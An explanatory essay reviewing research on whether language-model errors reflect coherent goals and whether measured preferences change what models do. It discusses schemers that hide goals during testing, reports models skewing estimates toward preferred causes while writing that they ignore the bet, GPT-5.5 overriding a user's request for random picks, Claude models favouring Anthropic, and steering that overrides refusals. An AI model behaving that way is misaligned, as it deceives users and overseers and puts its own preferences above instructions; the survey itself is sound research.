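Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen 3 family in the summer of 2025, with at least 30 attempts per question. They used two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and the harder GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. They also used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that check the model's code, and safety questions, such as whether a model would accept being switched off. For the exams, they mostly reported a version of the measure that uses logarithms instead of squares, but both versions showed the same trends.

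On SWE-bench, a model's code either passes or fails each test, so error-incoherence is high when the model fails tests that it passes on other attempts. Failing the same test on two attempts counts as the same error, even if the code is wrong in different ways.

The clearest finding was that error-incoherence rose as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. The evidence is weaker for the safety questions, because the published charts leave out question sets with no noticeable trend. In one of the most variable cases, a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

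Questions that lead to long reasoning are usually harder, which could explain the trend. To control for this, the researchers split the attempts at each question at that question's median reasoning length. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had substantially higher error-incoherence, so difficulty can't fully explain the trend. This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes scattered errors, although it could, because on many questions a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one can. But when the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model has got lost.

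Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions, while on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right target faster than they learned to reach it reliably. This variance differs from the variance in the exams because the networks always wrote the most probable next digit, so it came from 4,096 different starting points rather than from repeated attempts at the same problem.

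Averaging several attempts (ensembling) made errors less scattered. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As the theory predicts, averaging E attempts divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged. A low error-incoherence score therefore isn't evidence of a goal, because even a model that only guesses can get one. For the model that guesses evenly among four options, averaging 32 attempts cuts the variance from 0.75 to about 0.02 and the error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.03, so nearly all the remaining error is bias.

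### Scattered errors with a goal behind them

Hägele and colleagues argue that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of 99.9%, but RobertM sees no reason to conclude that it won't pursue a harmful goal. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it doesn't measure the total error. If two models have the same bias, the one with more variance has the higher error-incoherence. RobertM also points out that in most of the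 experiments on model size, error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models got larger.

Sohl-Dickstein, who also worked on the 2026 paper, replied that the model in RobertM's example would still be safer, because any wrong goal it pursued would vary between copies and over time unless training had directly taught it that goal. Sohl-Dickstein also argued that a deceptive schemer, a model that hides a goal of its own, "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures".

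That is true only if the schemer acts on its goal consistently while researchers measure it. A schemer that behaves perfectly during tests adds nothing to the measured bias. One that acts on its goal in one attempt out of ten and answers correctly in the other nine matches the third row of the table and scores 0.9.

David Johnston gave the best defence of the inference in the discussion of RobertM's post. He argued that a system that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal would usually have no reason to act at random, so its failures should be consistent. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against this kind of system. Johnston still considers the results "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI. Another commenter pointed out that acting at random is sometimes the best strategy, as in many competitive games, where even a perfect player would look scattered.

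The inference is weakest when a model lacks the skill to achieve its goal. A novice chess player always wants to win but loses in a different way each time. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another forum post, makes a similar point about long tasks. A model may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, or fail to look up something it needed to know, even if its values are fine. The post proposes repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision and, separately, giving the model a way to ask for more information. Errors that persist after both changes would be better evidence of a problem with the model's values. The post reports no results, but researchers could run this test on existing failures.

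The researchers conceded the part of the dispute that was about wording. One of them wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name than "coherence", and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologized for sloppy writing in the blog post. On model size, Sohl-Dickstein now claims only that more intelligent models don't consistently make more coherent errors, but still calls the effect of task length "extremely robust".

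### Questions without a right answer

Error-incoherence is hard to apply to most preference survey questions because it needs a known right answer. Suppose a model chooses to save the executive 90% of the time and the old woman 10%. The squared-error version gives 0.9 if a researcher counts the executive as correct and 0.1 if the researcher counts the old woman as correct, even though the model's behavior is the same. The variance doesn't depend on the researcher's choice, so it is still usable, but by itself it measures only how much the answers vary, as the noise in a random utility model does. Hägele and colleagues similarly measured how much the meaning of answers to open-ended safety questions varied, without dividing by an error.

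Even when a question has a right answer, the bias can have two sources. The model's average behavior may depart from what training rewarded, or training may have rewarded something its developers didn't intend. Hägele and colleagues believe the second source was negligible in their tasks. They worry that it would dominate where developers specify the goal badly, because more capable models would get closer to the wrong target. Exam questions can't show how likely this is, because a model trained to please its users, for example, might answer accurately in an exam but flatter them in conversation.

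### Consistent errors without a goal

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the consistency of wrong answers more directly, as the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model's wrong answers to a problem are B, B, B and C, three of the six possible pairs match, so the score is 0.5. Right answers don't affect the score.

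Althoubi compared two Qwen 3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, with reasoning on and off. Each answered every problem in five math, science and general-knowledge tests eight times. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on. For the smaller model on the hardest GPQA questions, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77%. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes got different problems wrong. But wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that could be limited to problems both modes got wrong at least twice.

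This result and that of Hägele and colleagues can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Hägele and colleagues compared longer reasoning with shorter, while Althoubi compared reasoning with none. The two measures can also rise together. Suppose that without reasoning a model picks A, the right answer, half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. With reasoning, it picks A 90% of the time and B 10%. The chance that two wrong answers match rises from 50% to 100%, while error-incoherence rises from 0.63 to 0.9. Reasoning also made preferences more consistent in most of the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested.

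Consistent mistakes also seem to persist in larger models. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found that questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in every sample were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones. Nobody seems to have repeated Hägele and colleagues' measurements on the much stronger models released since.

A model with no goal can still repeat a mistake if it follows a fixed rule of thumb. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) asked Google's Gemini each question about a video three times. When Gemini was wrong, it often misread the video in the same way in at least two of the runs, for example by counting something twice because it appeared in two shots. The majority answer was right less often than a single ordinary answer, scoring 77.4 against 78.5. Althoubi cites a similar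 result from Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, where majority voting lowered accuracy on 57% of hard science problems for one small model and 66% for another. Imitation can also cause consistent errors, because a model that has read a popular misconception many times may repeat it every time.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of this agreement a simple preference for one answer could explain. They estimated how often a model gave each answer to a question, simulated independent answers with those frequencies, and checked how strongly the simulated answers agreed when the most common one was wrong. On GPQA, this reproduced 81–93% of the agreement for GPT-4.1 and nearly all of it for five open models, including recent Qwen and Gemma models. On math problems without answer options, it reproduced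 only 59–78% for GPT-4.1. We can't tell from this method why a model prefers a wrong answer, but a separate preference on each question is enough to produce most of the agreement.

If a model has a goal, its errors on different questions should favor the same outcome. The shopping assistant would recommend the same company's headphones, chargers and speakers, whereas a model that counts things twice would make mistakes that benefit nobody consistently. Error-incoherence can't distinguish the two, because it squares the bias on each question before adding the results, which discards the bias's direction. Researchers could instead check whether the errors favor one outcome across many questions, and then remove the cues that a simpler rule might use. If the assistant is only recommending the best-known brand, it should stop favoring the company when the questions cover products for which a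 rival is better known.

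## Whether measured preferences change what a model does

An assistant with the hidden goal of selling one company's headphones should recommend them, and it should also write a better product description for them than for a rival's if that would raise sales. An assistant that has only learned to name the company when asked for a recommendation has no reason to write a better description. Similarly, a model that ranks saving 60 pandas above saving one cockroach in a preference survey may want the pandas to live, or it may have learned how such questions are usually answered. Only a model that wants the pandas to live should work harder when they are at stake.

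If a model has a coherent goal, it should try harder for outcomes it ranks higher, wherever effort can help. If it has a bundle of heuristics, the ones it uses to answer surveys may be unrelated to the ones it uses to write essays. If it is imitating a person, it may or may not try harder, depending on how well it plays the part. Someone who cared about pandas would probably try harder to help them, and so would a model that portrayed such a person well. Extra effort therefore wouldn't distinguish a goal from a consistent character, but a lack of extra effort would be evidence against both.

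### A prize for good writing

Zhou and Ackerman ran this test on seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted each model's utilities and then entered it in imaginary competitions. In one, the model had to write an essay on why cities should replace street parking with bike lanes, and a sponsor would fund a project to save 60 giant pandas if the essay won. They paired each prompt with another that differed only in the promised outcome, with one outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. The other tasks were grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese.

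Three other language models compared the two pieces of writing without seeing the promised outcomes. Of the 8,400 pairs, 3,865 had a winner, and the analysis left out the ties. On average, the piece written for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

This result would mean little if the judges couldn't detect better writing, or if the models wrote equally well whatever the prompt said. Zhou and Ackerman tested both possibilities by changing other parts of the prompt. The table shows how often the first version in each comparison won, and how many of 59 text features, such as length and use of rare words, moved in the direction the judges preferred.

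| Comparison | Wins | 95% interval | Features moving the preferred way |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% | 52.5% |
| Told to make the greatest possible effort, or not | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% | 88.1% |
| Told it is a "world-class" writer, or a "skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% | 66.1% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% | 40.7% |

Telling the models to try harder raised their win rate to 26.8 points above chance. The interval for the models' preferred outcomes ends at 3.6 points above chance, so the effect of promising those outcomes is probably less than a seventh as large. The failure reports were about 66 words longer when the models were told to try harder, but less than two words longer when the promised outcome ranked high instead of low.

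The harmful outcomes, such as research into bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups, appeared in the same part of the prompt as the preferred ones and lowered the quality of the writing even after the researchers removed refusals. The models were therefore not ignoring the promised outcome altogether. But a trained aversion to harmful material could lower quality without the model weighing any consequences, so this control doesn't show that good outcomes should have had an effect too.

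The controls also determined which tasks were worth using. According to their forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the researchers first tried standard tests of science, math and coding. Urging the models to try harder didn't change their scores, so finding that a promised outcome didn't change them either would not have been evidence about the models' desires.

### Whether the stakes were high enough

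If the promised outcomes were too unimportant to matter, the win rate should rise as the difference in utility grows. The estimated slope was 0.0040 (95% interval −0.0123 to 0.0203). Zhou and Ackerman also compared promised outcomes with a prompt that promised nothing, and the slope of the win rate against the outcome's utility was 0.0047 (interval −0.0060 to 0.0154). Neither slope differs reliably from zero.

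These intervals are wide enough to allow a moderate effect. In a version of the first analysis that adjusted for model, task and subject, the win rate rose by 0.7 percentage points per unit of utility, with an interval from −1.8 to 3.2. Across the range of utility differences, from 0.31 to 4.23, the estimated rise is about 3 points, with an interval from a fall of 7 points to a rise of almost 13. The average win rate is better evidence that preferred outcomes have little effect.

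One possible exception was the tenth of pairs with the largest differences in utility, where the high-ranked outcome won 57.3% of the time. According to the forum post, this came from the political policies, where the models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked low, such as a nationwide ban on abortion. High-ranked policies did no better than a prompt with no outcome. This looks more like an aversion to particular subjects, which the bundle account would predict, than a ranking that affects effort across all outcomes.

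Comparing high-ranked with low-ranked outcomes can also fail to detect a goal. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning from 40% to 50% but lowers the model's utility by 0.5 units. The effort is worthwhile for an outcome worth 10 units, where it gains 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit, but not for an outcome worth 1 unit, where it gains only 0.1. If effort doesn't lower the model's utility, though, the model should do its best for both outcomes. Even the low-ranked outcomes were often good, such as saving one person's life, so the model could care about both outcomes and write equally good essays for them.

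The models wrote no better for a high-ranked outcome than when nobody had urged them to try, although a model like that should at least have improved. Essays written for high-ranked outcomes beat those from the prompt without urging 48.6% of the time, with an interval from 45.7% to 51.4%. The request for more effort had easily beaten that same prompt. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than a prompt that promised nothing. Letting the models reason before writing didn't change the result.

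This is good evidence against a coherent goal that both covers these lives and policies and guides the models' writing. It fits a bundle of separate habits, with one for answering surveys and another for writing essays. It also fits imitation of human survey answers, but not a convincing portrayal of a writer who cares about the prize.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

A preference can affect people through a model's advice even if it never makes the model work harder, so the forum post goes too far in concluding that seemingly misaligned preferences of this kind are probably not a safety concern.

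In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models from two unnamed companies to compare 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, the models advised a user which of two recipients to support. The rankings from the two tasks correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. All five also refused more often when the choice involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83.

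Users who followed this advice would send money to the charities the model preferred. But asking which recipient is preferable is nearly the same as asking which one deserves a donation, and the prompt for advice described the decision as subjective. A model that has learned to describe one charity as better than another will do so in both cases, so all three accounts predict this result.

Slama and colleagues then tested performance on yes/no questions about short passages, where a correct answer would help the user win money for a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no relationship. In the model with the stronger positive effect, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Longer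 tasks involving web research and computer security showed no significant effect, but that experiment used only ten recipients and could have missed a small one.

A model pursuing a goal would have no reason to do worse for recipients it prefers, but incidental associations between a recipient's name and the questions could shift accuracy slightly in either direction. Slama and colleagues consider learned associations a likely explanation, but they also suggest that training to be helpful may suppress the preferences. If so, the preferences might affect performance more in models with less of that training.

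Accuracy is a poor measure of effort when a model already does as well as it can. In *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026), promising money for correct answers had no detectable effect on 23 models across eight tasks from experimental economics. But average accuracy was at least 90% on four of those tasks, and trying harder may not help a model count the zeros in a large grid.

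### Reported motivation

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, reached a much more positive conclusion. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate their motivation for about 1,300 tasks from 0 to 100. The models did the tasks in separate conversations, and another language model judged the results. Performance correlated at 0.33 with motivation reported beforehand and at 0.41 with motivation reported afterwards. When a model consistently chose one task over another, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average.

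Most of the disagreement with Zhou and Ackerman probably comes from comparing different tasks. For example, the models reported little motivation to count to a billion, which they also couldn't have done well. If a model's motivation rating partly reflects how well it expects to do, ratings will predict performance even if motivation has no effect on effort. This objection also appears in the forum post. Zhou and Ackerman avoided the problem by keeping the task the same and changing only what success would achieve.

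Nahum and colleagues also ran experiments that kept the task the same and added a sentence before it. Promising $1,000 raised the models' reported motivation and made them more likely to choose the task, but had mixed effects on how well they did it. Calling the task futile reliably lowered both effort and performance. The added sentence included the words "no point in trying hard", so the models may have been following the suggestion. Where the two designs are similar, the results mostly agree. Remarks about how hard to try change the work, but promised rewards don't reliably improve it. Threatening to take money away worked better than promising it in most of the models, possibly because they imitate people's sensitivity to losses.

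Other results suggest more directly that the models are imitating people. Across 60 tasks, the models' reported motivation correlated at 0.47 with people's estimates of how motivated a typical person would be. The models also reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they can't do.

### When the answer decides the outcome

Preferences seem to have much larger effects when a model can get the outcome it prefers just by giving a particular answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for their most accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Other prompts swapped the two causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so the estimates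 of a model that ignored the bet should have benefited the good cause half the time.

About 90% of the estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped the good cause, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6. If p is this share, the bias is 2(p − 0.5), which is about 0.8 for the first three models and 0.16 for GPT-5.6. The models may partly have been trying to please the user, who would presumably rather support a good cause. When the estimate decided only whether the user or a friend would choose the charity, Claude models still favored the user, though less strongly.

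Another of these experiments used the models' own preferences. Each model rated 100 leisure activities and was later shown pairs of them and told to pick one from each pair at random for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. Giving it a clock as a source of random digits lowered the correlation to 0.53. It often decided how to turn the time into a choice only after seeing the time, which let it pick the activity it preferred. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

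GPT-5.5's picks went against the user's instructions, so obedience can't explain them. A goal could explain them, but so could a habit of steering people away from risky or controversial activities. Betley and colleagues found that the models' own preferences usually predicted the picks better than the models' ratings of what would be good for the user, but the two sets of ratings were highly correlated.

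One small experiment found a link between preferences and effort. Models had to send bitcoin to a recipient using a tool that always returned an error. They tended to try more times before giving up when they liked the recipient more, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These correlations are imprecise because there were few recipients. With 15 recipients, the 95% interval around 0.42 would run from about −0.12 to 0.77. The researchers excluded refusals, but a milder reluctance to help controversial recipients could still explain some of the difference in effort. Even so, this experiment is the most direct challenge to the idea that preferences affect only what models say.

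In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to start on the one they chose. Most chose the shorter of two versions more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This tendency was stronger in more capable models. The researchers argue that training doesn't easily explain the tendency, because training often rewards models for doing tedious tasks. But people avoid tedious work too, so the models could be imitating them.

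Wang and colleagues also report a strong preference for what they call leisure. They asked models to write whatever they liked, then wrote questions whose answers would resemble what the models had written. Nearly all the models preferred these questions to ordinary ones. This may show only that the models tend to produce similar text in both settings, which they could do without wanting anything.

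### Changing the evaluation inside the network

A model might evaluate each option without using that evaluation to choose. Researchers can test this by changing the evaluation inside the network and seeing whether the choice changes. Mazeika and colleagues had already used a probe to read utilities from a network's internal activity. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) also altered that activity.

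Researchers had Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, choose which of two tasks to do, and used its choices to fit a utility to each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the network's activity after it read a single task. The predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 on new tasks and 0.83 on tasks from topics left out of the training.

A probe could predict a model's preferences just by recognizing the type of task, such as math problems if the model likes math. To test whether the probe tracked the model's evaluation instead, Gilg and colleagues told the model to play an evil character. The probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless ones for the ordinary assistant, but 1.15 points higher for the evil character. A similar probe trained on a separate network that only represents text scored harmful tasks 3.23 points lower for the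 assistant and 1.01 points lower for the evil character. The text may therefore account for some of the change in the first probe's scores, but probably not all of it.

The researchers steered the model's choice between two tasks by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the model's activity at the words of one task and subtracting it at the words of the other. At strengths of up to 6% of the activity's usual size, this moved the chance of choosing a task from about 1% to about 99%. Using a random direction instead of the probe's weights had no effect.

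An earlier forum post on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reported a shift of only about 17 percentage points, on pairs where the model's choice was already uncertain. The shift was likely small in part because of where in the network the researchers intervened. The earlier probe read layer 31 of 62, but the later work found steering most effective at layer 23.

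These results are good evidence that the network represents something about each task separately and that this helps cause the choice. That strengthens the case against explaining the choices by rules that apply only to particular pairs. It is less certain what the direction represents. A commenter on the forum post suggested that it might mark whatever the model is likely to write about next. The reply was that the probe reads a single task, with no alternative to choose from. This partly answers the objection, but the prompt still asks the model to do the task, so the direction could be a general signal to go ahead. The later paper reports that steering along it can also override refusals of harmful requests, which fits that interpretation.

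The same direction worked for other characters, and steering along it moved their choices from about 5% to about 95% on average. The evil character's utilities were slightly opposed to the assistant's, with a correlation of −0.15, but the assistant's probe still predicted them with a correlation of +0.24 when applied to the network's activity during the evil role. The network seems to reuse some of the same internal representations for what its current character favors. This fits the imitation account better than the idea that the network has a single goal of its own, although each character could still have a coherent ranking.

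### What could hide a goal

The models may not have believed that a sponsor would save pandas because of an essay about bike lanes. According to the forum post, however, harmful outcomes in the same prompts did change the writing, and when the models reasoned, they accepted the scenario far more often than they questioned it. Neither point rules out disbelief, because a trained aversion can work whether or not the model believes the offer, and written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer. In the giraffe experiment, Claude models repeatedly wrote that they were ignoring the bet while moving their estimates toward the good cause. But that bet had a large effect even though it was no easier to verify than the sponsor's promise, so doubt alone probably doesn't explain why the promised outcomes had none.

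Asking for more effort improved the results on the writing tasks, so the models weren't already doing their best. The extra effort produced longer texts with rarer words, which the judges liked. A model that preferred to save pandas may have failed to write this way because it wasn't told what the judges liked. Telling every model what the judges reward would remove this explanation. With the failed payments, the way to help is obviously to try again, which may be why effort followed preference there.

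A model could also have a goal that the promised outcomes don't affect. If it wanted only to satisfy the user, it would try harder when asked and ignore the pandas. That goal fits the writing results well but doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 favored its own preferences when a user asked for a random choice. Other goals might concern subjects that weren't on the list. Claude models, for example, gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, the company that makes them, than when the user named another company.

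Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models because of the cost, whereas Betley and colleagues did, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the models rather than the tasks. Entering Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same writing competitions would help answer that. In an open model such as Gemma, researchers could also steer the model's internal evaluation of the promised outcome. If that changed which outcome the model chose but not how well it wrote, the evaluation would help determine the model's choices without motivating it to work harder.
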